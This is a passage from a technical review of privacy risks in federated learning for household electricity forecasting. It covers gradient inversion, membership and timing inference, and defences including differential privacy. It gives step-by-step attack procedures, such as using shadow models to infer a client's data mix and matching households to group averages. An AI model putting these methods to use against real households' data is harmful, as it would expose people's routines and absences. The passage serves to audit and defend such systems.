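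Another possible reason is that the classifier learned to recognise the patients themselves rather than traces of them in the model. Koren and colleagues' attacker has no shadow models and learns from known members and known outsiders. The brain-wave data had only about 14 patients in each group, and the signals include a description of the true series. An auditor can check whether the classifier is recognising patients by training it on the true series without the forecasts. If it still works, it isn't measuring leakage from the model.

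On electricity data, an attack on the N-HiTS model found 73% of customers using the seasonality signal, the best result, but only 21% using the trend signal. No signal was best in every setting, so an audit should try several.

### Machines with several sensors

Models that predict machine failures may use one sensor or many. Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and at Ericsson hypothesized that a model trained on several features resists membership inference better than one trained on a single feature. For *Machine Learning Model Complexity as a Mitigation Strategy Against Industrial Espionage* (2025), they trained models of varying complexity on industrial time series and attacked them using only their outputs. They also asked an expert what a successful attack would mean for industrial espionage.

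A factory shouldn't rely on extra sensors to protect its data. Johansson and colleagues list the three channels of the brain-wave data among the likely reasons it leaked more than the electricity data, since an attacker has more to compare in each window. Koren and colleagues' heart traces had 12 channels, and the attack found nearly every training window for one model but barely worked on others. The type of model seems to matter at least as much as the number of features, so a company should test the model it plans to share, with all the sensors that model will use.

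### Inferring events from one round to the next

In federated learning, clients may train on new data in each round, so their updates can reveal when something happened. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *FL-TIA* on systems that detect attacks on computer networks, using network traffic rather than energy data. A meter that trains on its latest week of readings would create the same risk.

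They wanted to infer what share of a client's recent training data was attack traffic. Their attacker intercepts the client's local model and works as follows:

1. Generate artificial traffic records that resemble real ones.
2. Train shadow models on known mixtures of attack traffic and normal traffic. Three of these serve as reference points, with 1%, 50% and 99% attack traffic.
3. Run the same records through the client's model and the reference models, and measure how similar their outputs are.
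4. Read off the mixture that would produce these similarities, using a curve fitted to 15 further shadow models.
5. Repeat this with the client's model from a later round. If the share has risen, an attack on the network probably took place in between.

The estimated shares were typically off by about 8 percentage points when the client had trained on 1,000 records, and by about 17 points when it had trained on 10,000. Sandeepa and colleagues conclude that clients with little data are more at risk, which would include a single meter.

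An attacker could train shadow models on weeks of load data with different numbers of empty days, then compare them with a household's model to estimate how many days the home was empty. A jump in the estimate would suggest a holiday. This is only a plausible extension, and it depends on the household training on recent readings. If each round draws windows at random from several years of readings, the update contains little information about last week.

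Sandeepa and colleagues also tried to identify the rounds in which a particular record entered the training data. They ran membership inference on successive versions of the model and looked for the point where the prediction changed from "out" to "in". This method was right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test used artificial records that the attackers had added to the training data themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a victim's real records.

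### What the server knows that these attackers don't

A server's operator doesn't need membership inference to find out which meters took part, because the server selected them. The operator might still want to know whether a household trained on a particular day's readings or, if the clients are network companies, which company holds a given home's data. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies the question of which client a training record came from.

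The attackers in Johansson and colleagues' study see only the forecasts of a finished model that averages over 20 customers. A federated server has the weights from every round and each client's update. Its operator can check whether a client's training reduced the error on a suspected window more than expected. The operator can also compute the gradient of that window at the weights the client started from and check whether the client's update points in a similar direction.

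Each training round adds a little evidence, as each window does, though rounds that reuse the same readings aren't independent either. Each meter's update also comes from a single household, and in the electricity tests, membership was easier to detect when there were fewer customers. The published figures for finished models could therefore understate what a server's operator can find out. Adding enough noise during training limits what any of these attackers can learn.

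Keeping the updates from every round can also weaken a protection that looks effective in a single round. *Rec-Def*, a companion paper by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, proposes that each client add a large random mask to its gradient, then subtract it in the next round while adding a new one. This cut the success of their attack on the timing of records from 69% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and barely affected the model's accuracy.

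But the masks cancel for the server too. If its operator adds up a client's updates from 100 consecutive rounds, the sum contains all 100 gradients and only the last mask. Sandeepa and colleagues discuss an attacker who combines two successive models and point out that the newest mask would still hide the update. They did not test an attacker who adds up many rounds. If a household trains repeatedly on the same readings, its gradients accumulate in that sum while the mask stays the same size.

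## Choose the model, the training settings and the form of the update

Anyone who sets up federated learning has to choose a model, a batch size, a number of local steps and a format for the updates. Some choices make the readings harder to recover, with little or no drawback. None of them guarantees protection, and several stop working once the attacker takes them into account.

### Recurrent models

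A recurrent model processes a series one value at a time and keeps a summary of the values so far, called the hidden state. Meijer and colleagues attacked two forecasters built on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. In both, a GRU condenses the past day into one final hidden state. One model then uses a fully connected layer to turn that state into all the forecasts at once, while the other uses a second GRU to produce the forecasts one after the other.

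TS-Inverse recovered little detail of the observations from either model, because the gates discard information and the gradient averages over all time steps. The first model still leaked the targets, since its last layer is fully connected and an attacker can calculate the targets of a single window directly. If the windows advance one day at a time, every day after the first is a target in some window, so the recurrent part protects only the first day of the year.

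The second model protected the data better. Its last layer has a single offset that all the forecasts share, and the gradient of that offset contains only the sum of the forecast errors. TS-Inverse reproduced the trend of the load but not its details. The loss of detail would hide the use of a kettle and probably the household's bedtime, but it may not hide a holiday, because comparing average consumption over several days is enough to detect many absences.

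Older attacks did no better on these models. According to Meijer, the search with the squared distance found the targets but blurred the observations, and the search with the cosine distance drifted to values outside 0 to 1. The learned attack produced a curve resembling the true one for Electricity 370 but lost all the detail on the private household data. An attacker can guess a regular business customer's day fairly well from auxiliary data, so even the partial success may depend little on the gradient.

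Recurrent models can forecast less accurately than a temporal convolutional network (TCN). *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Time-Series Forecasting* (Gupta and Torra, 2025) trained four models centrally on Electricity 370. The mean absolute error was 0.0899 for a GRU, 0.0226 for an LSTM and 0.0012 for the TCN. On motorway traffic, however, the GRU was the best of the four. The recurrent models had only 20 hidden units, so designers should compare the models on their own data before ruling out recurrent ones.

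A tiny model also limits what an attacker can learn from one gradient. A GRU with 20 hidden units has about 1,400 weights, while a batch of 16 windows with 96 readings each contains 1,536 readings. Because the gradient has fewer numbers than the batch, an attacker can't recover every reading from it without outside knowledge. This protection weakens over time, since after 100 rounds the server has received about 140,000 numbers about the same household. An attacker who knows what a typical day looks like also needs fewer numbers to recover the readings.

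### Larger batches

The batch size is the easiest setting to change. Meijer tested the attack that uses the absolute distance, without the penalties that TS-Inverse adds, on Electricity 370 at increasing batch sizes. Each cell gives the error (sMAPE) on the observations, then on the targets.

| Model | 1 window | 2 windows | 4 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | below 0.001 / below 0.001 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.56 |
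| Convolutional | 0.002 / below 0.001 | 0.17 / 0.46 | 0.21 / 0.59 |
| TCN | 0.08 / below 0.001 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.13 |

Clients should not send a gradient computed from a single window. Using two windows instead of one gives most of the protection, and going from two to four adds much less. The TCN hides the observations but leaks the targets, while the two simpler networks do the reverse. One likely reason for this difference is that the hidden units of the simpler networks respond almost identically to different windows, at least early in training. The last layer's gradient then reveals the sum of the forecast errors but not how much each window contributed to it.

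These tests used batches of at most four windows. In other fields, even a batch of 32 does not guarantee protection. *ARES* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructed photographs from batches of that size, even when clients rounded their gradients coarsely or deleted part of them. Its strongest competitor, Robbing the Fed, relies on a server that alters the model, so comparing the two gives little evidence about what an honest-but-curious server could reconstruct.

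For load data, the choice of windows matters as much as their number. If a meter takes 32 consecutive windows of 96 half-hourly readings, each starting half an hour after the last, the batch appears to contain 32 × 96 = 3,072 readings but has only 127 different ones, because neighbouring windows share all but one reading. An attacker who knows this has only 127 values to find. If the meter draws its 32 windows at random from the whole year, most of the readings in the batch are different. Shuffling takes little extra computation, and most training software does it by default, but a meter that trains on each day's data as it arrives can't draw windows from the whole year.

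Larger batches reduce accuracy only slightly if the designers compensate for the smaller number of training steps. The amount of data in one home limits the useful batch size, because a year of readings contains only 182 non-overlapping windows, and any more would repeat readings already in the batch.

### More local steps

More local steps should also help, because the server then receives only a sum of gradients. No one has yet measured the effect on load data. Meijer and colleagues attacked one gradient per round, and their code repository still lists attacks on updates from a real federated run as future work.

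At a low learning rate, the sum of the gradients from several local steps is close to a single large gradient, so raising the number of steps is not enough to protect the data. If the meter takes five steps on the same 32 windows, the server receives roughly five times the gradient of those windows, which is no harder to attack than one gradient. Five steps on five different batches of 32 give the same protection as one batch of 160. Designers should therefore count the different windows in each update and not rely on the number of steps for protection. At a higher learning rate, an attacker can still simulate the steps, but this takes more computing.

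Many local steps can also make the shared model worse. Load curves differ between households, so a meter that trains for a long time on its own data pulls the weights towards that household's usage. The average of many such models can forecast badly for everyone. But federated averaging already uses several local steps to save messages, so most schemes get this protection without any drawback until accuracy starts to drop.

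### Joining later in training

Updates probably leak more early in training, when the model's errors are large. A supplier could therefore train the first version of the model on public load curves, such as the London data, or on volunteers' data. Other households would join only once the forecasts are reasonably accurate. This should not reduce the model's final accuracy and may speed up training.

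Using a model that already forecasts well does not protect a batch of one window, because the attacker can calculate the targets by division. This works equally well for small and large errors, until the numbers are too small for the computer to store precisely. Such a model also does not protect unusual days, such as the first with a new car charger, which dominate the gradient even more once the model forecasts ordinary days well.

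### Deleting or distorting parts of the gradient

Clients can also alter the gradient before they send it. Meijer and colleagues tested three such changes on Electricity 370 with a fully connected model. Pruning, which sets the smallest entries to zero, barely helped, and the attacks still reached errors of about 0.01 or lower. Sign compression and random noise stopped most of the attacks.

It makes sense that pruning fails. If a meter deletes 90% of the 2,352 numbers in a single-layer forecaster's gradient, it still sends 235, more than the 96 readings in the window. The attacker can also see which entries are zero and leave them out of the comparison.

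The other two protections did worse against a learned attack trained on gradients altered in the same way. The attack's error on the observations was about 0.32 with sign compression and 0.22 with noise. At those errors, it would reconstruct a 500 W reading as roughly 360 or 690 W with sign compression, and 400 or 620 W with noise. Both protections still reduced the attack's accuracy, since its error on the same model and data was 0.133 without any protection.

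It is unclear how much information about the customer's day survives in such a reconstruction, because Meijer and colleagues didn't compare the attack with a guess based on a typical day. But Wu and colleagues' tests on photographs suggest that a good part of it does.

The result for noise is also hard to use because Meijer and colleagues don't report how much noise they added, what share of the entries they pruned or any privacy budget. The standard deviation alone wouldn't be enough, because the effect of the noise depends on the size of the gradient's entries. If a gradient has a length of 1 and 2,352 entries, a typical entry is about 0.02, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is half as large. If a gradient of the same length has a million entries, a typical entry is 0.001 and the same noise is ten times as large. Even then, the attacker has a million noisy measurements of a few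 thousand readings, so much of the noise averages out.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes attacks on federated learning with images, in which clients train and send only small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. The attacks still produced images that resembled the originals with noise of 0.01 or a cap on the length of the gradient, but strong noise largely stopped them. Sending a smaller part of the model therefore did not by itself protect the images.

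### What distortion costs, and who knows about it

The clearest figures on the trade-offs of these measures come from image classifiers. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, by Ren and Zhang, compares several of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The table shows how similar the reconstructed photographs were to the originals, where 1 means identical.

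| Protection | Accuracy of the classifier | Similarity, older search attack | Similarity, attack with an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Noise, 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Someone who had tested only the older attack would have chosen pruning, because it seemed to protect as well as the stronger noise and reduced accuracy much less. But the attack with a generator still recovered the photographs almost as well as before. Forecasting errors may respond differently to pruning and noise, so these percentages are only a rough guide for load data.

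A protection has to hold against an attacker who knows about it. In federated learning, the server's operator usually does, because it writes the software that the meters run and so chooses the pruning rate or the noise level. An audit should therefore include at least one attack that the tester has retrained on protected gradients, and a search whose distance measure takes the protection into account. If a supplier tests a new protection only against older attacks, the results are weak evidence that it works.

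### Defences from late 2026

Researchers published two further defences in November 2026. Neither team tested its defence on a time series.

The first is Ren and Zhang's own method, NODE. It adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient and scales the noise so that the angle between the true and the protected gradient stays fixed. If the cosine of that angle is 0.2, the noise is about 4.9 times as long as the gradient, yet each training step still goes partly in the right direction. On CIFAR-10, NODE kept accuracy at 90.3% and cut the similarity for the generator-based attack to 0.24.

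The fixed angle still leaks information. An attacker who knows the setting can multiply the length of the protected gradient by 0.2 to get the exact length of the true one, which shows how badly the model forecast that household's day. If the batch holds one window, the attacker can also test a guess at the day's readings, because the gradient of the correct readings must have a cosine of exactly 0.2 with the protected gradient. A wrong guess would almost never pass. No method can have a finite privacy budget if an observer can rule out wrong guesses with certainty, which conflicts with Ren and Zhang's argument that, under certain conditions, NODE has the same budget as ordinary noise.

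The second defence changes what the clients share. *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another network. Each client sends only the hypernetwork's weights, and keeps the last layer of its model and the private input to its hypernetwork. Reconstructed photographs had a similarity of 0.28 to the originals, compared with 0.64 under federated averaging, and the models were more accurate in most tests.

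Guo and colleagues argue that the server can't invert the update because it lacks the last layer. They tested this against only the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues, on one image at a time, so their results don't show how the defence would fare against an attack designed for it.

A forecasting scheme could use the simpler half of the idea and keep each household's last layer in the meter. The server could then no longer calculate the targets from that layer, and a personal last layer may also suit the home better. But the division that reveals a layer's input works for any fully connected layer with offsets, including the first, whose input is the observation part of the window. With one window per batch, the server would still recover the observations exactly, and over a year these can cover nearly every reading.

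### Training on averages of similar customers

Unlike the measures above, which make the update harder to interpret, microaggregation changes the readings before training. A company that holds many load curves sorts them into groups of at least k similar customers and replaces each curve with its group's average. The update then contains information only about the averages, so even a perfect reconstruction reveals nothing more. Similarly, if a home battery disguises the load, a reconstruction reveals only the disguised load.

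Averaging load curves across households suits network companies better than single meters, because a meter has only one household's curve. A meter could average several similar days of its own, which would hide what happened on any one day but not the household's routine.

Gupta and Torra combined microaggregation with federated averaging, with each client holding the series of one region. They trained on groups of 2 to 12 series. The mean absolute errors for Electricity 370 were:

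| Model | One place, original data | Federated, groups of 2 | Federated, groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.0226 | 0.1983 | 0.1543 |
| GRU | 0.0899 | 0.2866 | 0.2121 |
| N-BEATS | 0.0028 | 0.1270 | 0.1067 |
| TCN | 0.0012 | 0.1828 | 0.1017 |

For electricity, the best federated error for the TCN is about 85 times its centralised error, so it is hard to accept Gupta and Torra's description of the federated results as comparable to the centralised ones. They ran three rounds of federated averaging against 40 rounds of centralised training, which could explain much of the gap. They also didn't train a federated model on the original series, so the comparison doesn't show how much error the averaging adds.

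Gupta and Torra's other surprising result is that larger groups mostly gave lower errors. They suggest that averaging removes noise and extreme values, which makes training more stable. However, they don't make clear which data they tested on. If they averaged the test series too, the lower errors would only show that averages are easier to forecast than single customers. They also didn't test their scheme against attacks.

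Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Hidden*, got the opposite result for accuracy. They trained forecasters on group averages of a year of half-hourly readings from 1,000 London homes, then tested them on the individual homes. The best model's error rose roughly 13%, from about 0.110 kWh per half hour with groups of 5 to 0.124 kWh with groups of 200. The homes used 0.21 kWh per half hour on average, so the forecasts were already poor with groups of 5. Neural networks, which most federated schemes use, lost more accuracy than tree-based models.

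Radovanovic and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which group a household belonged to. The attacker has the group averages as well as the households' load curves without names, and proceeds as follows:

1. Cut all the curves into weeks and use a neural network to turn each week into 48 numbers.
2. For each week of a household, find the most similar weeks among the group averages and pick the group that appears most often.
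3. Repeat this for all 51 weeks and choose the group that wins the most weeks.

With groups of 5, the attack was right for more than 40% of the homes, over 80 times the 0.5% expected from guessing at random among the 200 groups. With groups of 10, it was right for fewer than 30% of homes, less than 30 times as good as guessing. Radovanovic and colleagues suggest that moving from 5 to 10 may be a good compromise, since it reduces the model's accuracy only slightly.

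The comparison with guessing makes large groups look safer than they are. With groups of 200 there are only five groups, so even an attack that is always right would do just five times as well as guessing. The share of correct matches generally rose with group size. Large groups protect households because being in one reveals less about them.

Averaging gives less protection to households with unusual habits. One London home used little electricity between 4:00 and 6:00 and had three distinct dips in use, in late March, mid-July and mid-August. The attack assigned it to the right group at every group size. Another home, with ordinary winter heating, did not stand out enough for the attack to do the same. Grouping similar homes also preserves whatever they have in common. If all five homes in a group charge a car at night, the charging shows up in the group's average.

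The attacker in this test already had every household's original curve for the same year and knew that each household belonged to a group. Someone with those curves already knows most of what a meter can reveal, and gains mainly the other information attached to the group. Radovanovic and colleagues also attacked averages that a company had released, whereas the server in a federated scheme would first have to reconstruct them from the updates. A network company that trains on groups of 10 or more would therefore reveal much less to a curious server than one that trains on single homes, but it would have to accept less accurate forecasts.

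## Add noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person can change what a program releases. Training programs enforce this limit by adding random noise. It holds against any attacker, even one who knows how the program adds the noise or has better methods than exist today. Sign compression, pruning and noise of an arbitrary size do not guarantee such a limit. How well differential privacy protects a household depends on the numbers ε and δ and on what the designers count as one record.

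### What ε and δ promise

The definition starts from two data sets that differ in exactly one record, called neighbours. As Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, set it out, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible results,

probability that A(D) is in E ≤ e^ε × (probability that A(D′) is in E) + δ

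If D contains a household's data and D′ doesn't, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the household as without it, or the other way round. Seeing the result can therefore change an attacker's estimate of the odds that the household took part by a factor of at most 2.72.

The table applies this to a supplier that trains on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, so an attacker starts with a 1% probability that any given customer is a member of the training set. The last column gives the largest share of members that any membership inference attack could detect while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Both columns assume that δ is 0.

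| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 1% suspicion can rise to | Members an attack can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually stay well below them. But at an ε of 8 the mathematical guarantee rules out almost nothing, so any protection has to come from the practical difficulty of carrying out an attack. According to *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST treats an ε of 1 or less as strong privacy.

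The other number, δ, is the small probability with which the limit is allowed to fail. Designers usually set it below one divided by the number of records, but this rule is weak for small groups. With 100 households, it allows a δ of 0.004. A program that independently published each household's full load curve with that probability would satisfy this δ, yet it would expose at least one household in about a third of all runs. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this way, but a reader can't tell from the two numbers alone which kind of method was used.

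Differential privacy also doesn't hide what is true of customers in general. If a model learns that homes with heat pumps use the most power on cold mornings, an attacker can apply this pattern to any home with a heat pump, whether or not it took part in training.

### Clip, add noise and keep count

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each window in the batch.
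2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a cap C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every entry of the sum, and divide by the batch size. The factor σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. Take the training step and add its cost to a running total of ε.

Clipping limits how much one window can change the sum, so the program can calculate how much noise will hide any window's contribution. It also limits how much an unusual day, such as the first with a new electric car, can affect the batch.

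The order of the steps matters, and published pseudo-code sometimes gets it wrong. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues' version adds the noise after dividing by the batch size, which would make the noise 32 times too large for a batch of 32. The algorithm printed in Riedel, Belkilani and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing PV feed-in power forecasting through federated learning with differential privacy*, has a more dangerous error. The client updates its weights, then adds noise to the gradient, then sends the weights, so the server receives weights without noise. Both teams ran their experiments with Opacus, a software library that adds the noise at every training step, so their results may not contain these errors. Using such a library is safer than reimplementing the method from a paper.

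Step 4 is necessary because every round releases something new about the same household. If a meter sends updates with a noise multiplier of 1.1 and δ is 10⁻⁵, a single update has an ε of about 3.9. Adding up the ε of each round gives 39 after 10 rounds and 390 after 100. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 16 and 79, because the noise in different rounds partly cancels the attacker's gains. Programs called privacy accountants do this kind of calculation. Even with this tighter calculation, an ε of 79 is too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

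Privacy accounting also gives a lower ε when the server selects households at random. If it picks one household in ten each round, an outsider doesn't know which rounds include a given household's data. The lower ε applies only to observers who don't know this, which excludes the server's operator and anyone who can see which meters connect in each round.

### Choose what the guarantee covers

Differential privacy is defined in terms of one record, which can be a window, a day or a household. The choice of record can matter more than the value of ε. DP-SGD protects single windows because it clips the gradient of each window, but one reading appears in many overlapping windows.

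Take the windows from Johansson and colleagues' membership tests, which contain 100 past and 20 future hourly readings and start one hour apart. A reading then sits in 120 windows. If the guarantee for one window is an ε of 0.1 with no δ, the guarantee for larger units follows by multiplication:

| What the attacker wants to know about | Windows it affects | ε |
|---|---|---|
| One window | 1 | 0.1 |
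| One reading | 120 | 12 |
| One day | 143 | 14.3 |
| The customer's whole record | 14,881 | 1,488 |

An ε of 0.1 looks excellent, and an ε of 12 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 163,000. With a δ above zero the result is worse still. For k windows, the rule multiplies δ by

(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For 120 windows and an ε of 0.1, δ is multiplied by about 1.5 million. A δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes 15, and since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee gives a single reading no protection.

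This multiplication is a worst case. A random batch of 32 windows will usually contain none of the 120, and designers can prove a smaller figure with a privacy accountant that includes this effect. But they have to do that calculation for their own way of drawing windows, rather than quote the ε that the software prints, which refers to one window.

Spacing the windows further apart is an easy improvement. If each window starts 24 hours after the previous one, each reading appears in five windows. If the windows don't overlap, each reading appears in only one, but the customer has far fewer windows to train on.

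Even a good guarantee for a single day doesn't protect the routines and long absences that people may care about most. A family that goes to bed at eleven does so on most days of the year, so hiding any one day doesn't hide the habit. It doesn't hide a two-week absence either. To cover both, the guarantee has to treat all of a household's data as one record.

For household-level protection, the meter finishes all its local steps and then clips its whole update to length C. The household's total influence on a round can't exceed C, so the noise is scaled to C regardless of how many windows the meter used or how often each reading appeared in them. The privacy accountant counts the rounds in which the household takes part.

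A network company that holds many load curves can offer each home the same protection, but it has to compute and clip a separate update for each home before adding them up. Clipping the company's combined update instead would protect the company as a whole, including every home in it, but a scheme with 20 companies has far too few participants to average out the noise this requires.

The main obstacle to household-level protection is having too few participants. The noise must be large enough to hide one household's entire contribution, so it is small relative to the combined contributions only when many households take part.

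### Noise from every client or once on the sum

Designers also have to decide where to add the noise. Each client can add noise to its own update before sending it (local differential privacy), or the server can add noise once to the sum of all updates (central or global differential privacy).

Take a forecaster with 46,860 weights, a cap of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 on each weight has a total length of about

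1.1 × √46,860 ≈ 238

while the client's update has a length of at most 1. If 1,000 clients each add such noise, it partly cancels in the average and its length falls to 238 / √1,000, or about 7.5. If the server adds the noise once to the sum and then divides by 1,000, its length is only 0.24. In both cases the average of the true updates has a length of at most 1. So noise from the clients swamps the useful part of each round's average, while noise on the sum leaves most of it intact.

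The two variants protect against different people. The table assumes that all 1,000 households take part in each of 100 rounds, with a δ of 10⁻⁵.

| | Each client adds noise | Server adds noise once |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise in one update | 238 | 0 |
| Length of the noise in the average | 7.5 | 0.24 |
| ε against the server's operator | 79 | No limit |
| ε against other clients and users of the model | 1.1 | 79 |

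If the operator adds noise only to the sum of the updates, it receives each update without noise, and so does anyone who intercepts or steals the updates. Households have to trust the operator to add the noise, keep the updates secret and delete them, and they can't check any of this. This variant needs either a trusted server or a protocol that shows the server only the sum.

If the clients add the noise, nobody has to trust the server. But the protection against its operator is much weaker than a noise length of 238 suggests, because the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.1 in any single direction. An attacker testing a specific guess, such as whether the household's readings were the ones in a stolen file, can compute the update that the guess implies and measure only in that direction. The signal there is almost as large as the noise, and each round gives the attacker another measurement.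 Reconstructing an unknown day from scratch is much harder.

If each client added enough noise to bring the operator's ε down to 1 in this example, noise of about 250 would remain in the average of 1,000 updates. With a million households, about 8 would remain. Strong local protection for whole households is therefore realistic only for very large schemes or very small models.

Model size is the easier of the two to change, since the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. A single-layer forecaster with 2,352 weights would have noise of length 53 instead of 238. Designers can also train a large model on public load curves and let the households adjust only its last layer. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did this with image classifiers trained on public photographs. At an ε of 8, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.4% for one classifier and from 97.2% to 96.4%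 for a stronger one.

### What noise has cost in energy studies

Four studies have applied differential privacy to federated learning on energy data and measured the loss of accuracy. Three of them had fewer than ten clients.

- Delgado Fernandez and colleagues forecast the next hour's load of 100 London homes. Ten homes took part in each round, and the server added the noise.
- Bose, Zhang and Kim (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Load Forecasting via Personalized Model Obfuscation*, forecast the load of eight commercial buildings in New York one hour ahead. Each building kept the second half of its model private and added noise to its update of the shared half.
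- Riedel and colleagues forecast how much solar power three German households would feed into the grid.
- Dai and colleagues trained a model to detect when fridges, dishwashers and washing machines were running in nine British and American homes. They compared noise from the server with noise from the clients.

The first four rows of the table give the average percentage error. The solar power row gives the error on readings scaled to 0–1. The appliance rows give the average F1 score over the three appliances, where higher is better.

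| Study | What ε covers | ε | No noise | With noise | Each client alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado Fernandez and colleagues, fixed cap | A household, all rounds | 4.2 | 8.4% | 10.6% | Not tested |
| Delgado Fernandez and colleagues, adaptive cap | A household, all rounds | 3.9 | 8.4% | 9.3% | Not tested |
| Bose and colleagues | One building's update, one round | 1,000 | 8.0% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
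| Bose and colleagues | One building's update, one round | 1 | 8.0% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| Riedel and colleagues | "One element", not defined further | 6 | 0.013 (pooled data) | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Dai and colleagues, server noise | Unclear | 8 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Dai and colleagues, client noise | Unclear | 8 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

The last column is the most important when deciding whether to build such a scheme. A client that trains alone sends no updates, so it leaks nothing through them. In all three studies that included this comparison, clients training alone outperformed the noisy federated model at the privacy budgets in the table. Federated learning could still be worthwhile for homes with little history of their own, or when thousands of homes take part, but these studies don't test either case.

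#### London homes

Delgado Fernandez and colleagues have the only clear household-level guarantee of the four, because they clipped each home's whole update. Their ε of about 4 allows an attacker's odds on a guess about a home to change by a factor of 50 or more, which is not close to perfect privacy, although they describe it that way. Their δ of 0.004 is also high.

Their ε also holds only if nobody knows which ten homes took part in each round. A home takes part in about ten of the 100 rounds, and against an observer who knows which ones, the same noise gives an ε of about 15.

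The small loss of accuracy is surprising given how much noise the researchers added. Their model had roughly 30,000 weights, so the noise in each round's average was about 16 times as long as the largest possible average update. Even if all 100 updates had pointed the same way, the accumulated noise would still have been longer than the accumulated signal. One likely explanation is that each home trained the noisy shared model for one more pass on its own readings before the researchers measured the error. That last pass stays in the home, so it doesn't reduce privacy. But the errors of 9% to 11% may mostly show how well a home can train by itself, and the study doesn't compare them with the errors of homes that trained alone.

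The results also vary for reasons other than noise. The error was 15.7% at an ε of 5.5 but only 10.6% at the stricter ε of 4.2.

The study does have useful advice on clipping. The researchers had to try seven values for a fixed cap, and ε doesn't account for the private data used in that search. The alternative is adaptive clipping, in which the server adjusts the cap each round so that about half of the updates fall below it. This adjustment also uses private data, so the method adds a little noise to it and counts it in ε. Adaptive clipping cut errors by 9% on average. Models that compress the series through a narrow middle layer performed poorly with noise, so the researchers switched to a plain LSTM.

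#### Commercial buildings

In Bose and colleagues' study, the error barely changed between an ε of 100 and an ε of 0.1. It was 15.0% at 100, 16.6% at 10 and 14.9% at 0.1. The cap was 200 and the noise had a scale of 2 × 200 / ε, so even at an ε of 100 each shared weight received noise with a scale of 4 in every round, far more than the typical size of a weight. The shared half of the model was probably useless at an ε of 100 and below, leaving the private half to work with a scrambled input. The similar errors therefore don't show that strong privacy has little effect on accuracy.

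The error (9.4%) matched that of buildings training alone only at an ε of 10,000. These ε values are per round, and there were 4,000 rounds, so an ε of 0.1 adds up to 400 and an ε of 10,000 to 40 million. Without noise, sharing half the model cut the error slightly, from 9.5% to 8.0%.

#### Solar power in Ulm

Riedel and colleagues trained federated models whose error was about two and a half times that of local or pooled training. The share of variation in solar feed-in that the models failed to explain rose from about 0.5% to 3%. The team still describes the accuracy as only marginally worse and recommends the method to grid operators.

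Their settings don't include a δ. They define privacy for data sets that differ in "one element" but don't specify whether an element is a reading, a window or a household. With three households, a useful guarantee for a whole household would be impossible in any case. They also label some training runs with an ε of 0. Taken literally, that would mean the data had no influence on the model, so the label probably refers to runs without noise.

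#### Appliances in nine homes

Dai and colleagues' comparison is consistent with the arithmetic of local and central noise. At an ε of 4, the average F1 score was 0.45 with server noise and 0.20 with client noise. Accuracy obscures this difference because a dishwasher is off most of the time, so a model that always predicts "off" is nearly always right. With client noise at the same ε, the dishwasher model was 93% accurate but had an F1 score of 0.11.

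It is hard to tell what the paper's ε means. The paper defines the largest possible influence of one household as its maximum electricity consumption, but adds the noise to model weights, which are on a different scale. It also divides the variance of each client's noise by the number of households, nine. That makes sense if the server sees only the sum of the updates, where the variances add up to the full amount. But the paper presents this variant as needing no trusted server, and a server that sees individual updates would find only a ninth of the intended variance in each.

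#### A scheme with larger clients

Client-level protection has worked better outside energy. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (2025) forecasts COVID-19 cases, treating each county as a client and protecting its whole record. At an ε of 2, the forecasts came close to those without noise and explained about 94% of the variation. Below 0.5, they were unstable and unusable. The ε that worked depended on the phase of the epidemic, which suggests that a supplier should test its forecasts in both winter and summer before choosing one.

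Averages can also hide which groups the noise affects most. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* found that noise reduced the performance of a model for high blood pressure more on healthy people than on patients. In load forecasting, homes with unusual habits are most at risk because their updates tend to be large, so clipping shrinks them most. Suppliers should therefore report the error for these homes separately.

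### Does the noise stop attacks?

Meijer and colleagues criticize energy studies for discussing privacy budgets without testing attacks. This is true of three of the four studies, which don't show whether an attacker could reconstruct a load curve from the noisy updates. The experiment with noisy battery data doesn't show this either, and it didn't report an ε.

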